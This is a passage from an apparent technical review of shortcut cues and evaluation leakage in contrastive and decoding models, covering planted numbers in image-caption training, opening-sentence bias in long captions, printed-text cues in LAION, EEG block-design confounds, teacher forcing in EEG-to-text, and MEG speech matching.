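An encoder that responds only to position gives all B candidates the same embedding, so each gets a probability of 1/B. The loss is then log B, just as four captions with equal similarities gave a loss of log 4. Further training cannot lower the loss unless the encoder starts responding to something other than position. In this experiment log B was about 2.8, which corresponds to 16 sequences.

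The contrastive loss nevertheless fell to about 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the right candidate instead of 6%. According to Moon and colleagues, with the first shortcut closed, the model used another one by recognising the document. Two tokens from one text about volcanoes, for example, probably have more similar vectors than tokens from texts about volcanoes and tax law. The model can then choose the candidate from the right text without predicting what comes next.

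This time the first block also learned to predict the next token, which prevented a collapse. The table shows the loss of the complete model on new text. Every model except the one in the first row has two separately trained blocks.

| Training of the first block | Next-token loss | Difference from ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training of the whole model | 2.771 | – |
| Contrastive loss only, same-sequence negatives | 7.33 | Collapsed |
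| Next token and contrastive loss, same-position negatives | 2.925 | +0.154 |
| Next token only | 2.799 | +0.028 |
| Next two tokens | 2.788 | +0.017 |

The model did worse with the contrastive loss than with next-token prediction alone, by 0.126, which is about 50 times the 0.0025 difference that Moon and colleagues measured between two identical runs. The improvement from 7.33 to 2.925 does not show how much the new negatives helped, because the second run also added next-token prediction.

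The evidence for the document shortcut is weaker than the evidence for the position shortcut. A loss below log B proves that the model used something besides position, but it could have used real information about the coming text. The poorer next-token predictions suggest that the model gained little of this information. A more direct test would compare the loss on candidates from unrelated documents with the loss on candidates from documents about the same subject.

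Features can encode both identity and content. The speech features of van den Oord and colleagues distinguished 251 speakers with 97.4% accuracy and were still useful for recognising speech sounds.

Moon and colleagues think contrastive training might still work for language models if the negatives controlled for both position and document, but they did not design such a scheme. One could feed the same document to the model from several starting points, so that different passages fall at the same position. All candidates would then share both position and document. If the loss still fell below the logarithm of the number of candidates, the model would have to be using either the content of the passages or a third shortcut.

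## Images and captions: planted numbers and opening sentences

Captioned photographs are convenient for studying shortcuts because a researcher can plant a cue in both the picture and its caption, train a model, and then test it with the cue removed. Ordinary captions also contain cues that nobody planted. A long caption often opens with a sentence that summarizes the rest, and a web caption may repeat words printed in the picture.

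### A number on every photograph

Bleeker and colleagues gave each photograph a six-digit number. They placed handwritten digits across the top of the picture and added the same digits to the end of its captions, so that one about a baseball player ended in "1 0 1 9 9 2". They picked a random handwritten example of each digit every time, so the image encoder had to recognise the digits rather than match a fixed pattern of pixels. The numbers were unrelated to the content, which remained available in both picture and caption.

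The photographs came from Flickr30k (31,000 pictures) and MS-COCO (about 123,000), which both have five captions per picture. The team trained VSE++, a small image-caption model, from scratch and fine-tuned CLIP on the new data, using the InfoNCE loss for both.

When the test pairs had numbers too, both models matched all of them correctly. When the test pairs had no numbers, VSE++ did no better than guessing. On Flickr30k, it ranked the right photograph out of 1,000 first for 0.1% of captions, in the top five for 0.5% and in the top ten for 1.0%. The same model trained without numbers ranked the right photograph first for 39.5% of captions.

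After fine-tuning on numbered pairs, CLIP still found the right photograph for 44.9% of Flickr30k captions, compared with 72.4% after fine-tuning without numbers. On MS-COCO, it found the right photograph for 7.3% of captions, compared with 46.3%. Both scores after training on numbered pairs were lower than CLIP's scores before any fine-tuning, so this training had damaged features the model already had.

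The digits cover part of the picture, and a model trained on numbered pairs might also do worse when the numbers are missing. To test for these effects, Bleeker and colleagues put numbers only on the photographs or only on the captions, where they could not help with matching. On ordinary test pairs, CLIP then did as well as when trained without numbers, and VSE++ did only slightly worse. Giving every pair the same number did not affect CLIP either. The damage therefore occurred because the numbers were useful for matching.

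In another experiment, they drew each pair's number at random from about 2ⁿ values. As n increased, fewer pairs in a batch shared a number, and both models did worse on ordinary test pairs.

### Feature suppression in earlier experiments

The design adapts the random-number experiment of Chen and colleagues, who stored each picture's number in extra channels alongside red, green and blue. On small photographs, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the network ignore the colour channels completely. Fifteen bits allow 32,768 different numbers, so in a batch of 1,024 about 97% of pictures would have a number that no other picture shared. The network still ignored colour with other contrastive losses and with MoCo's queue of negatives.

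They also overlaid handwritten digits on photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted by the object shown. As they increased the number of different digit images, the network became better at recognising digits and worse at recognising objects. A network trained with object labels was hardly affected.

The network could learn several objects at once if none was much easier to detect than the others. It learned digits as well from canvases with up to eight handwritten digits of equal size as from canvases with a single digit. When a canvas had two digits of different sizes, accuracy on the smaller one fell abruptly as the size difference grew. At a temperature of 0.2, it was 98.3% when the larger digit was twice as wide, 87.5% at two and a half times and 24.9% at three times. A temperature of 0.05 delayed the drop. Accuracy was still 88.5% when the larger digit was three times as wide, but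 only 39.9% at four times.

Robinson and colleagues formally defined feature suppression. An encoder suppresses colour if the embeddings of red objects have the same distribution as those of blue ones, and distinguishes colour if the two groups of embeddings never overlap. Most real encoders fall between these extremes, so experiments usually measure how accurately a simple classifier can predict a feature from the embeddings.

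They tested whether harder negatives prevent suppression, using their artificial images with ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. They made the matching task harder by lowering the temperature, which gives more weight to the most similar negatives, and by sampling similar negatives more often. The embeddings represented colour well and shape and texture poorly when the task was easy, and the reverse when it was hard.

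A theorem in the same paper explains the exchange. If a positive pair and all its negatives have the same colour, then under the paper's idealised assumptions, any encoder that reaches the lowest possible loss suppresses colour. This is because colour no longer helps to find the partner, and using the whole embedding space for the other features spreads the candidates further apart. Matching negatives on a cue can therefore remove the cue from the embedding as well as from the matching task. This is harmless for a serial number, but not for a meaningful cue such as a protein's length.

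Researchers are still studying harder negatives for captions. *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* (2026) finds that synthetic negatives, generated directly as embeddings, fail when simply added to image-caption training, and develops a modified scheme called SNAP.

### Latent target decoding

Bleeker and colleagues tried two remedies on the numbered photographs. The first, latent target decoding, makes the caption's embedding preserve the caption's meaning. It works in four steps:

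1. Sentence-BERT, a separate text encoder that is already trained, turns the caption into a target vector.
2. The caption encoder produces its usual embedding for matching.
3. A small additional network, the decoder, tries to predict the target vector from that embedding.
4. Training reduces the prediction error along with the InfoNCE loss.

If an embedding contained only the number 101992, the decoder could not use it to predict a target that also reflects a baseball player at bat. The remedy acts directly only on the caption encoder, but it probably affects the image encoder through InfoNCE, since a picture's embedding can match a caption's embedding more closely if it represents the same content.

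The two losses can simply be added together. Alternatively, training can treat the prediction error as a constraint with an upper bound η, using the combined loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}}+\lambda\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}}{\eta}-1\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}$ is the prediction error. Training adjusts the encoders to lower this sum and adjusts the weight λ to raise it. If the bound is 0.2 and the error is 0.3, the bracket equals 0.5, so λ grows and gives the error more weight. Once the error is below 0.2, the bracket is negative and λ shrinks. VSE++ did best on the numbered pairs with bounds of 0.05 and 0.01, much tighter than its best bounds on ordinary pairs (0.2 and 0.1).

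### Implicit feature modification

The second remedy comes from Robinson and colleagues, who wanted to avoid exchanging one feature for another. Implicit feature modification makes each matching problem harder by changing the embeddings. For each photograph, it asks which small shift of the candidate captions' embeddings would raise the loss most. The gradient gives a simple answer: move the true caption directly away from the photograph's embedding and move every negative towards it. If all the shifts have size ε, the true pair's similarity falls by ε and the others rise by ε. The modified loss is

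$$\ell_i^{\varepsilon}=-\log\frac{\exp((s_{ii}-\varepsilon)/\tau)}{\exp((s_{ii}-\varepsilon)/\tau)+\sum_{j\ne i}\exp((s_{ij}+\varepsilon)/\tau)}$$

Training uses the average of this loss and the ordinary one, and needs no additional passes through the encoders.

In the earlier example with four photographs, the dog on a beach had a similarity of 0.6 to its own caption, and that caption had a probability of 0.930. With ε = 0.1, the photograph's four similarities become 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the probability drops to 0.644. The gradient on the true caption is then about five times as large, so the encoders continue to learn from a pair they had almost solved.

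On their artificial images, this improved the representation of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures they tried. The gains on real images were smaller. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.1%. On lung scans, the embeddings explained 61.5% of the variation in one measure of lung function, up from 56.6%.

### What the remedies restored

The table shows the percentage of photographs for which each model ranked a correct caption first. None of the test pairs had numbers. The last three columns are for models trained with numbers.

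| Model and dataset | Trained without numbers | No remedy | Latent target decoding | Implicit feature modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 86.9 | 57.2 | 64.0 | 73.8 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 63.8 | 13.6 | 18.9 | 23.4 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 52.6 | 0.1 | 24.7 | 0.0 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 42.2 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |

For CLIP, implicit feature modification worked better than latent target decoding, but it recovered only about half of the lost performance on Flickr30k and a fifth on MS-COCO. For VSE++, it had no effect, while latent target decoding recovered almost half of the lost performance on Flickr30k and about a tenth on MS-COCO.

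Implicit feature modification may have failed with VSE++ because it lowers the similarity of true pairs and raises that of other pairs by a fixed amount, ε, whatever feature produced the similarity. The planted number alone can give true pairs a similarity near 1 and other pairs a similarity near 0. With ε at 0.05, the modification narrows that gap by only 0.1, so encoders that respond only to the number still solve the task easily. CLIP started with features for the content, and a larger gradient may have helped preserve them. Latent target decoding can help a model trained from scratch because it rewards content directly, but it depends on a second encoder already trained to represent the meaning of sentences.

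### Opening sentences in long captions

*CLIP Is Shortsighted* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) describes a cue that no one planted. CLIP's text encoder accepts only 77 tokens, or about three or four sentences. Long-CLIP raises this limit to 248 and fine-tunes CLIP on 1.2 million pictures with captions of about 170 tokens each, mostly so that users can search with detailed descriptions. A language model wrote these captions, which usually begin with a summary of the picture and then give the details. People tend to write long captions the same way.

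An opening summary such as "a lively street market in daylight" is often enough to pick out one picture from a batch of unrelated ones, so the encoders can lower the loss without using the later sentences. Long-CLIP adds to the problem by also training on the first sentence alone as a short caption. The summary accurately describes the picture, so this is not leakage, but relying on it is a shortcut if the user wants to find one particular market among many.

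Lavoie and colleagues first tested four models trained mainly on short captions: CLIP, its open replication OpenCLIP, and Google's SigLIP and SigLIP2. They used the first two sentences of captions from DOCCI, a set of 5,000 pictures with detailed descriptions. Together, the two sentences average 47 tokens, well within the models' token limits. Adding "This is a photo." before them, up to five times, made all four models worse at retrieval, although it removed no information. Swapping the two sentences also lowered every model's score, by 8.5 points for SigLIP2. On Urban1k, a set of 1,000 street scenes, the swap made little difference to the original CLIP.

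Long-CLIP had the same weakness with whole captions. Its caption-to-image accuracy on DOCCI fell by 9.7 points when the first and fourth sentences were swapped and by 17.1 when the first was removed. Images were also slightly more similar on average to the summary alone (0.320) than to the full caption (0.308), so adding correct details weakened the match.

The swap is better evidence of a shortcut than the deletion, because deleting the summary also removes real information, and any model should do worse without it. Swapping keeps every word, though it can leave a pronoun without its noun and make the caption harder to follow.

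### Three changes to the captions

The correction, DeBias-CLIP, leaves the architecture of Long-CLIP as it is. It still trains on the full caption, but replaces the second, short caption:

- The short caption no longer includes the summary.
- It consists of a random selection of the other sentences, in random order.
- Blank tokens move from the end of the text to the beginning, so that the words occupy later positions and the encoder learns to use those positions.

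The table adds these changes one at a time and shows the percentage of captions for which the model ranked the right picture first. COCO and Flickr30k have short captions, and the other two sets have long ones.

| Training | COCO | Flickr30k | Urban1k | DOCCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-CLIP, one pass through the data | 40.4 | 34.1 | 79.5 | 71.4 |
| Long-CLIP, three passes | 40.6 | 33.9 | 82.7 | 75.2 |
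| Summary dropped | 42.2 | 35.7 | 92.6 | 80.9 |
| Other sentences sampled | 41.9 | 35.8 | 92.5 | 80.8 |
| Blanks moved to the front | 43.0 | 36.6 | 93.0 | 79.7 |

The second row is the fair baseline because the DeBias-CLIP versions also trained for three passes. Dropping the summary raised accuracy over that baseline by 9.9 points on Urban1k and 5.7 on DOCCI. The other two changes together added about one point on short captions and had mixed effects on long ones.

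A test with SmartCLIP, another method for long captions, makes it less likely that these gains come from giving the model more varied captions. SmartCLIP trains on the beginning of each caption, cut off after a random number of sentences. When Lavoie and colleagues kept the random cutoff but started from the second sentence, accuracy rose from 87.4% to 90.1% on Urban1k and from 78.0% to 79.7% on DOCCI.

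DeBias-CLIP also depends less on sentence order. The next table gives the change in caption-to-image accuracy, in percentage points, for larger versions of the models.

| Model | DOCCI, first and fourth swapped | DOCCI, first removed | Urban1k, first removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-CLIP | −8.7 | −18.3 | −20.2 |
| SmartCLIP | −6.9 | −15.9 | −20.1 |
| TULIP | −7.3 | −16.1 | – |
| DeBias-CLIP | −2.0 | −12.1 | −10.8 |

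DeBias-CLIP still loses 12.1 points on DOCCI without the summary. Much of Long-CLIP's 18.3-point loss may therefore come from information missing from the caption, and only the rest from over-reliance on the first sentence.

TULIP's losses are close to SmartCLIP's, even though it encodes the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions, which might be expected to remove a preference for early tokens. Averaging over all tokens to form the embedding did not help either. A smaller Long-CLIP lost 11.0 points after the swap with this change and 10.4 without it. The bias seems to come mainly from the captions, although some from the original pretraining persists. With the DeBias-CLIP recipe applied, SigLIP and SigLIP2 still lost 6.1 and 6.5 points after the swap.

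The standard benchmarks gave little warning of this, because their captions also begin with a summary.

### Words printed in the picture

Text inside web pictures is another natural cue. The caption of a concert poster often repeats the words on the poster, so encoders can match the two by recognizing those words. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) measured how common this is in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion image-caption pairs. Text-recognition software found words in 54.6% of the pictures, and in about 61% of those, the caption contained at least one of the words. Overall, 15% of caption words appeared in the picture, or 30% when the count allowed for misread letters.

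To see whether CLIP uses these words, Lin and colleagues painted over all the text in the pictures and compared each picture's similarity to its caption before and after. The average similarity fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over other areas of about the same size and shape lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the drop came from the missing text. Some pictures matched their captions better afterwards, because the printed words had been irrelevant.

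LAION-2B includes only image-caption pairs with a CLIP similarity of at least 0.28, so CLIP's preference for pictures that contain words from their captions could have shaped the data used to train later models. OpenCLIP, which trained on LAION-2B, responds more strongly to printed words than CLIP. Its average similarity between a word and a plain picture of that word was 0.368, compared with 0.317 for CLIP. Caption words also appeared in the pictures less often in CC12M, a collection built without CLIP, where the share was 6%. The collections differ in other ways too, so this does not prove that the filter was the cause.

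Lin and colleagues then trained new models on selected subsets of three million pairs and tested how well they classified ImageNet pictures. Printed text in the training pictures did little harm unless the captions repeated it. Models trained on a random subset reached 20.4% accuracy, and those trained on pictures containing text that the captions did not repeat reached 19.3%. When every word of the caption appeared in the picture, accuracy was 1.2%.

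This result resembles the collapse of VSE++ on numbered photographs but may have a different cause. The numbered pairs still had full descriptions, which the encoders failed to learn. A caption made up entirely of words printed in the picture may describe nothing else about it, which would leave little content to suppress. A larger-scale comparison also leaves the cause unclear. With 12 million pairs, leaving out all pictures with text raised accuracy from 36.0% for a random set to 40.9%, but the filtered set also contained about twice as many pictures without text. A cleaner experiment would keep the same pictures and descriptive captions, and remove the printed words from only half of the pictures.

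Reading the text in images can also be useful. Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, another image-text model, with and without pictures containing text. Training only on such pictures raised caption-to-image accuracy from 31.8% to 70.1% on a dataset whose captions require reading, but lowered it from 50.0% to 42.9% on COCO.

As a remedy, they trained a CLIP model on 107 million pairs in which the software had found no text. The average similarity between words and plain pictures of them fell to 0.163. The model classified 52.6% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 63.3% for the original CLIP. The original had nearly four times as much data, so it is unclear how much the filtering affected accuracy.

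Later work has tried to correct models after training, usually to prevent typographic attacks, in which someone misleads a classifier by putting the wrong word on an object, such as a label reading "piano" on a cup. *Dyslexify* (2025) proposes a defence that intervenes in CLIP's internal mechanisms. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) locates the parts of the network that carry the shapes of words and suppresses them when the model is in use. Accuracy on pictures without misleading text hardly changes. Such a method can stop a model from relying on printed words, but it cannot add visual features the model never learned because reading was enough during training.

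### From planted cues to natural ones

The planted numbers are an extreme case because they identify every pair, are easy to detect, and are unrelated to the content. Bleeker and colleagues acknowledge this last point and suggest extending the experiments to more natural data. The total collapse of VSE++ therefore does not show that ordinary captions would cause the same failure. Models trained on LAION-2B classify pictures well even though, in about a third of the pairs, the caption repeats words printed in the picture.

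The link between a cue's strength and the damage it does seems to hold for opening sentences too. With planted numbers, ordinary retrieval got worse as more pairs in a batch had a unique number. An opening sentence also singles out most pictures in a varied training batch, but it is less effective among similar pictures. When the original CLIP had only the first sentence instead of the first two, its image-to-caption accuracy fell by 21.5 points on Urban1k, where every picture is a street scene, and by 9.5 points on the more varied DOCCI. Training without the summary also helped more on Urban1k, as one would expect if the summary was enough for training but not for telling street scenes apart.

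Unlike a planted number, a natural cue such as a summary or a shop sign is part of the content, so removing it discards information. DeBias-CLIP kept the summary in the full caption and worked best when the loss on the shortened caption had a weight of only 0.1 to 0.25. Higher weights made retrieval worse for both short and long captions.

Whether the remedies carry over to ordinary pairs is less certain. On these pairs, latent target decoding raised VSE++'s image-to-caption accuracy by about 1.5 points and left CLIP's almost unchanged. Implicit feature modification made VSE++ slightly worse and changed CLIP's score by less than a point. Perhaps ordinary Flickr30k and COCO captions contain no strong shortcut. Or perhaps the test captions contain the same shortcut as the training captions, in which case a model that stops using it may gain nothing on the test.

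No published experiment appears to have tested these two remedies on a known natural cue. Long-CLIP would be a good candidate, since its dependence on the opening sentence is easy to measure. One could train it on unchanged captions with each remedy and then swap the first and fourth sentences. If a remedy works on natural cues, the swap should lower accuracy by clearly less than 9.7 points, and accuracy on captions in their original order should not fall.

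## Brain recordings: decoding the time of recording instead of the stimulus

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp through dozens of electrodes, often a thousand times per second. To pair a recording with what a person perceived, researchers note when each picture, word or stretch of speech began and extract the EEG that follows. They do the same with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity.

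The brain's response to a single picture is faint, and the recording also contains slow voltage drift, for example from the skin. The drift is unrelated to the picture, but it can indicate when in the session the recording was made. If certain pictures are shown at certain times, a model can use the drift instead of the brain's response to identify the picture. Like the 0.04-second grid in video, this cue comes from the way researchers arranged the data.

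### Forty object classes in forty blocks

*Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification* (2016), by Spampinato and colleagues, reported that a network could identify which of 40 kinds of object was in a photograph from under half a second of the viewer's EEG. It was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The classifier also produced EEG embeddings, which the team trained a second network to predict from the photographs.

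Six people each saw 2,000 photographs, 50 from each class, for half a second apiece. All 50 photographs of a class appeared in one 25-second block, followed by ten seconds of blank screen. The team used 80% of the photographs for training and 10% each for validation and testing, so every test recording came from the same block as many training recordings of its class.

Suppose the voltage at one electrode stays around 12 microvolts during the dog block and 7 during the piano block. A classifier that learned these values would correctly label test recordings from these blocks even if the recordings contained no response to the stimuli.

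The cue would also work in contrastive training. Suppose the encoders have to match 200 recordings to their photographs among 200 candidates, five from each class. If they had learned only to link each block's drift to its class, they would rank the right photograph first 20% of the time, compared with 0.5% by chance, and always in the top five.

### Separating the block from the class

Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018) challenged the result in a preprint, *Training on the test set?*, and later in a journal article, *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*. On the original data, a classifier reached 92.9% accuracy using a single one-millisecond sample of EEG from a random moment of each presentation. One sample cannot show how a brain response unfolds over time, so the classifier must have used something that changed little during the block.

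They then recorded new EEG with the same photographs, shown once in blocks by class and once in random order. They analysed the data with and without a filter that keeps only frequencies between 14 and 71 hertz and so removes slow drift. In a further test, they relabelled the random-order recordings, giving each run of 50 consecutive photographs its own arbitrary label in place of the object classes.

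The table gives the accuracy of two classifiers, a linear support vector machine and a convolutional network, for the one participant in the preprint. Chance accuracy is 2.5%. The journal article covers six participants and reports the same broad pattern.

| Order of photographs | Label to predict | Filter | Support vector machine | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By class | Object class | No | 100.0% | 85.9% |
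| By class | Object class | Yes | 4.5% | 60.5% |
| Random | Object class | No | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Random | Object class | Yes | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Random | Arbitrary block label | No | 100.0% | 95.4% |
| Random | Arbitrary block label | Yes | 2.7% | 47.7% |

The high accuracy on object classes disappeared when the photographs were shown in random order. That alone could mean that random order weakens the brain's response. The arbitrary labels are better evidence that the classifiers decoded the time of recording, because they recognised the blocks almost perfectly even though the photographs in each block had no class in common. The convolutional network still reached 47.7% accuracy after filtering, so filtering reduces the timing cue but does not remove it.

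On the original data, filtering out frequencies below 14 hertz lowered the original model's accuracy from about 93% to 32%. Every classifier fell to about chance when trained on five of the original participants and tested on the sixth. This result is weaker evidence of a leak, since a model may also fail on a new person because brain responses differ between people.

A comparison within one person avoids that problem. One participant in the journal article went through the block design three times, twice with the classes in the same order and once in a different order. Without filtering, a classifier trained on one run and tested on another beat chance when the order was the same, but not when it differed. The classifier could therefore use time since the start of the session as a cue, even across separate runs.

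Li and colleagues also tested the second network, which predicted EEG embeddings from photographs. They replaced the EEG embeddings with random vectors that were more alike within a class than between classes. On a new collection with 30 kinds of object, a classifier using the predicted vectors reached 95.9% accuracy, compared with 89.7% for the original EEG-based version. The two versions started from different image networks, so the gap is only weak evidence that the random vectors work better, but there is no sign that the EEG contributed anything beyond the class labels.

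From these results they concluded that either of two conditions contaminates a block-design experiment. The first is that test recordings come from the same block as training recordings of the same class, or were made close to them in time. The second is that the training and test sets present the classes in the same order. They also examined 122 recent papers on EEG classification and found similar problems in a significant fraction of them.

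### The original team's reply

Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020), in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, conceded that drift in unfiltered data had inflated the first result. When they kept only frequencies from 55 to 95 hertz, the original model reached 21.8% accuracy and a newer one 48.8%. They argue that activity this fast is unlikely to contain a cue that lasts for minutes.

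One test for a remaining time cue was to apply the trained models to recordings from the blank screens between blocks. Drift should make the models label these recordings as one of the two neighbouring classes more often than the 5% expected by chance. They chose a neighbouring class in 3.8% to 9.1% of cases.

They also recorded their own random-order data and repeated the test with arbitrary block labels. Accuracy was between 5% and 20%, depending on the model and the filter, compared with the 53.3% that Li and colleagues reported for filtered data. They blame the difference on Li and colleagues' sessions, which lasted over 23 minutes with no reported breaks, whereas their own block-design sessions lasted about four minutes. They argue that tired participants stop responding to the pictures, which leaves mostly drift in the signal. They also object that training a separate model for each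 person, as Li and colleagues did, makes drift easier to exploit.

The point about long sessions is reasonable, and the size of the leak probably varies between laboratories. But the reply does not make the 48.8% result valid, because the test photographs still came from the same blocks as the training photographs. Removing slow voltages also does not remove slow changes in the strength of fast activity, which can occur as a participant's muscles tense. The blank-screen test is not decisive either, because a model trained on responses to pictures may handle blank screens badly whether or not it relies on drift.

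Their own data also count against the objection about separate models. Training their best model on all participants together raised its accuracy on arbitrary block labels from 8.9% to 15.8%. Accuracy on the true classes in their random-order data was at chance (2.1% to 3.0%), even though those sessions lasted only 11.5 minutes. They say this is because the random order suppresses the responses, but it still means that neither team decoded the 40 classes without blocks.

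An experiment that met both objections would show each class in several short blocks, in a different order each time and with regular breaks, and would test on blocks left out of training. Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, members of Li's group, later concluded in *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* that there are strong limits to recognising objects from EEG.

### Text from EEG and the true previous words

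Systems that turn EEG into text had a leak in their evaluation. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examined a widely followed design by Wang and Ji. Participants read film reviews and Wikipedia sentences while an eye tracker recorded which word they were looking at. The software reduces the EEG for each word to 840 numbers, an encoder turns these into embeddings, and BART, a pretrained language model, generates the sentence one word at a time.

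During training, a model that decodes text from brain recordings usually receives the true previous words at every step, a technique called teacher forcing. Earlier studies also used it during evaluation. When predicting the last word of "the film was far too long", the model would already have the first five words, from which a language model can often guess the last without the recording. This is leakage, because a patient who wants to communicate cannot supply the previous words.

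Jo and colleagues trained the model on either EEG or random numbers and tested each version on both. They did this with and without giving the model the true previous words. The test sentences did not occur in training. The scores below are BLEU-1, roughly the percentage of generated words that also occur in the correct sentence.

| Trained on | Tested on | With true previous words | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
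| EEG | EEG | 39.3 | 13.7 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.3 | 13.9 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.7 | 14.1 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.7 | 14.2 |

Giving the model the true words nearly tripled its score, and the EEG made no difference in either column. Without the true words, the model generated stock sentences. For a lukewarm film review, it wrote about a man elected to the House of Representatives in 1946. Common words alone are apparently enough to score about 14.

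T5, another language model, scored slightly higher on EEG than on noise when it was trained on EEG and tested without the true words: 16.6 versus 15.4, and 16.8 versus 15.7 on a second selection of texts. But versions that had never received any EEG scored 15.5 and 16.3, so the difference is weak evidence at best.

The choice of metric can hide the problem further. Some studies score a generated sentence by its embedding-based similarity to the correct one. In *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that answering "the the" for every sentence scores 0.868 on one such metric, BERTScore, which is higher than the score of about 0.84 that a published MEG decoder had reached.

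*Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) reports that several representative systems generate nothing useful without the true previous words. It also reports evidence that decoding without them is feasible, and introduces COFETT, a benchmark recorded with 128 electrodes for evaluating such decoding. *Guiding LLMs to decode text via aligning semantics in EEG signals* (2026) also decodes without the true previous words, and trains an encoder to align the EEG for each word with the word's meaning. Both papers improve the method, but it is possible to score 14 points without any brain signal, so a score from such a system means little unless the system's score on noise is reported with it.

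### The limits of the noise test

Replacing the recordings with noise is an easy test that works for both matching models and text generation. *Decoding EEG Brain Activity for Multi-Modal Natural Language Processing* used a version of it to check whether EEG improves text classifiers. In detecting relations between words, adding the full EEG signal mostly gave worse results than adding noise, although some single frequency bands did better.

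The test is informative mainly when the model scores well on noise, because it must then have another source of information. A low score on noise does not prove that the model decodes the stimulus from real recordings. For example, the 40-class model would presumably have dropped to chance on random numbers, because they contain no drift, and so passed the test.

Misaligned real recordings make a better control. *Brain-to-text*, which used electrodes placed directly on the brain, estimated chance performance by shifting the training recordings by half their length while leaving the labels in place. This preserves the typical properties of brain activity and the frequencies of the labels, but the labels no longer match the recordings.

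### Matching MEG to speech

The best evidence that contrastive training can pick up real brain responses comes from speech decoding. In *Decoding speech from non-invasive brain recordings*, Défossez, Caucheteux and colleagues (2022) used MEG or EEG recordings of 169 people listening to stories and sentences. They trained a brain encoder to match three seconds of a recording to a pretrained speech model's embeddings of the same three seconds of sound. They used CLIP's loss, but only in the direction from brain to sound.

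On one MEG dataset, the correct segment ranked first among 1,594 candidates 44% of the time and in the top ten 72.5% of the time. On a second MEG dataset, the figures were 36% and 67.2%. The paper's random baseline placed the correct segment in the top ten about 2% of the time. EEG results were far weaker, with 19.1% and 31.4% in the top ten on two datasets, roughly four times the random baseline.

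Every segment lasts three seconds, so duration cannot identify a pair, as it could have if the team had matched whole sentences. Sentences of 2 to 10 seconds have 960 possible lengths at 120 samples per second. By the formula for protein lengths, duration alone would correctly match about 95 sentences in a set of 100.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much a model can gain from the duration of its input. They trained a network to convert MEG into input for the speech recogniser Whisper and checked how often the correct next word or word fragment ranked first. One version used whole sentences, padded to a common length with the padding masked, and the other used three-second windows cut from the sentences.

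| Input | Whole sentences | Three-second windows |
|---|---|---|
| Real MEG | 90.6% | 5.1% |
| Noise | 66.3% | 1.5% |
| Random guessing | 0.8% | 0.05% |

Noise contains no information about the speech, so the 66.3% score on noise must come from the length of the input, which the padding and the mask reveal. The drop for real MEG is harder to interpret because a short window also contains less of the sentence. With short windows, real MEG still scored higher than noise, but only by 3.6 points.

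They then repeated the matching experiment of Défossez and colleagues with their own encoder and three-second windows. The correct sound ranked first among 1,464 candidates 44.4% of the time. When they fed noise to the same trained encoder, accuracy was 0.08%, close to the chance level of 0.07%. The encoder reached 21.7% on a Dutch MEG dataset with 825 candidates. On EEG, with 388 candidates, it scored below 1%, close to chance.

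Sentence length can become a shortcut again after training. Zhang and colleagues also combined the scores of all windows from the same sentence, which raised accuracy from 44.4% to 52.1%. Without a correction for the number of candidate windows per sentence, accuracy rose to 71.2%, but part of this gain came from sentence length, because long sentences have more windows adding to their scores. Even with the correction, the gain depends on knowing which windows belong to the same sentence.

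### Splits by sentence and by recording

Each window starts at a fixed offset from a word, so neighbouring windows overlap heavily. If a speaker says a word every 0.4 seconds, two neighbouring windows share 2.6 of their three seconds. A random split would put one in the training set and the other in the test set, leaving almost nothing new in the test. It would also put the same passages in both sets when several people hear the same story, or one person hears it twice.

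Défossez and colleagues therefore put all recordings of a segment in the same split, made sure no sentence appeared in more than one split, and removed segments that overlapped across splits. Zhang and colleagues also split by what the person heard and removed duplicates from the candidates.

Overlap among the test candidates could still inflate a top-ten score, since an encoder that found only the right few seconds of a story would often rank the correct window in its top ten. But these encoders do not seem to err by picking windows close to the correct one. When Zhang and colleagues' model was wrong, it picked a window from a different sentence 95.7% of the time.

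A split by sentence does not control for the time of recording, because training and test sentences come from the same sessions. In the English MEG dataset, participants heard the stories in two identical sessions, so a split by session would not fully remove the time cue either if the order was the same. An encoder might use drift to identify which story was playing, and all segments of a story might share features of its sound. A stricter test would hold out both the sentences and the sessions, and vary the order of the stories. New datasets may make this easier, such as *LibriBrain*, which has an unprecedented amount of MEG per person according to *MEGConformer* (2025). With that much data, researchers can hold out whole sessions without also changing the participant.

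Even so, drift is unlikely to explain most of the MEG result. Both teams subtracted each channel's average over a short stretch at the start of the window, which removes any constant offset. When Zhang and colleagues limited the candidates to windows from the correct sentence, accuracy rose to 88%. Those windows are often less than a second apart, too close for slow drift to separate them reliably, so the encoder must have used something that changes as quickly as the speech does.

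This result is about listening. The software uses the soundtrack to find when each word began and cuts the MEG recording to match. That gives no unfair advantage in matching, because all the candidates follow the same rule, but a sentence that a patient only thinks has no soundtrack to provide the timing. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey of the field, accordingly treats successful output and reliable communication as separate achievements.

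## Drug molecules and protein targets: one-sided cues and overlapping test sets

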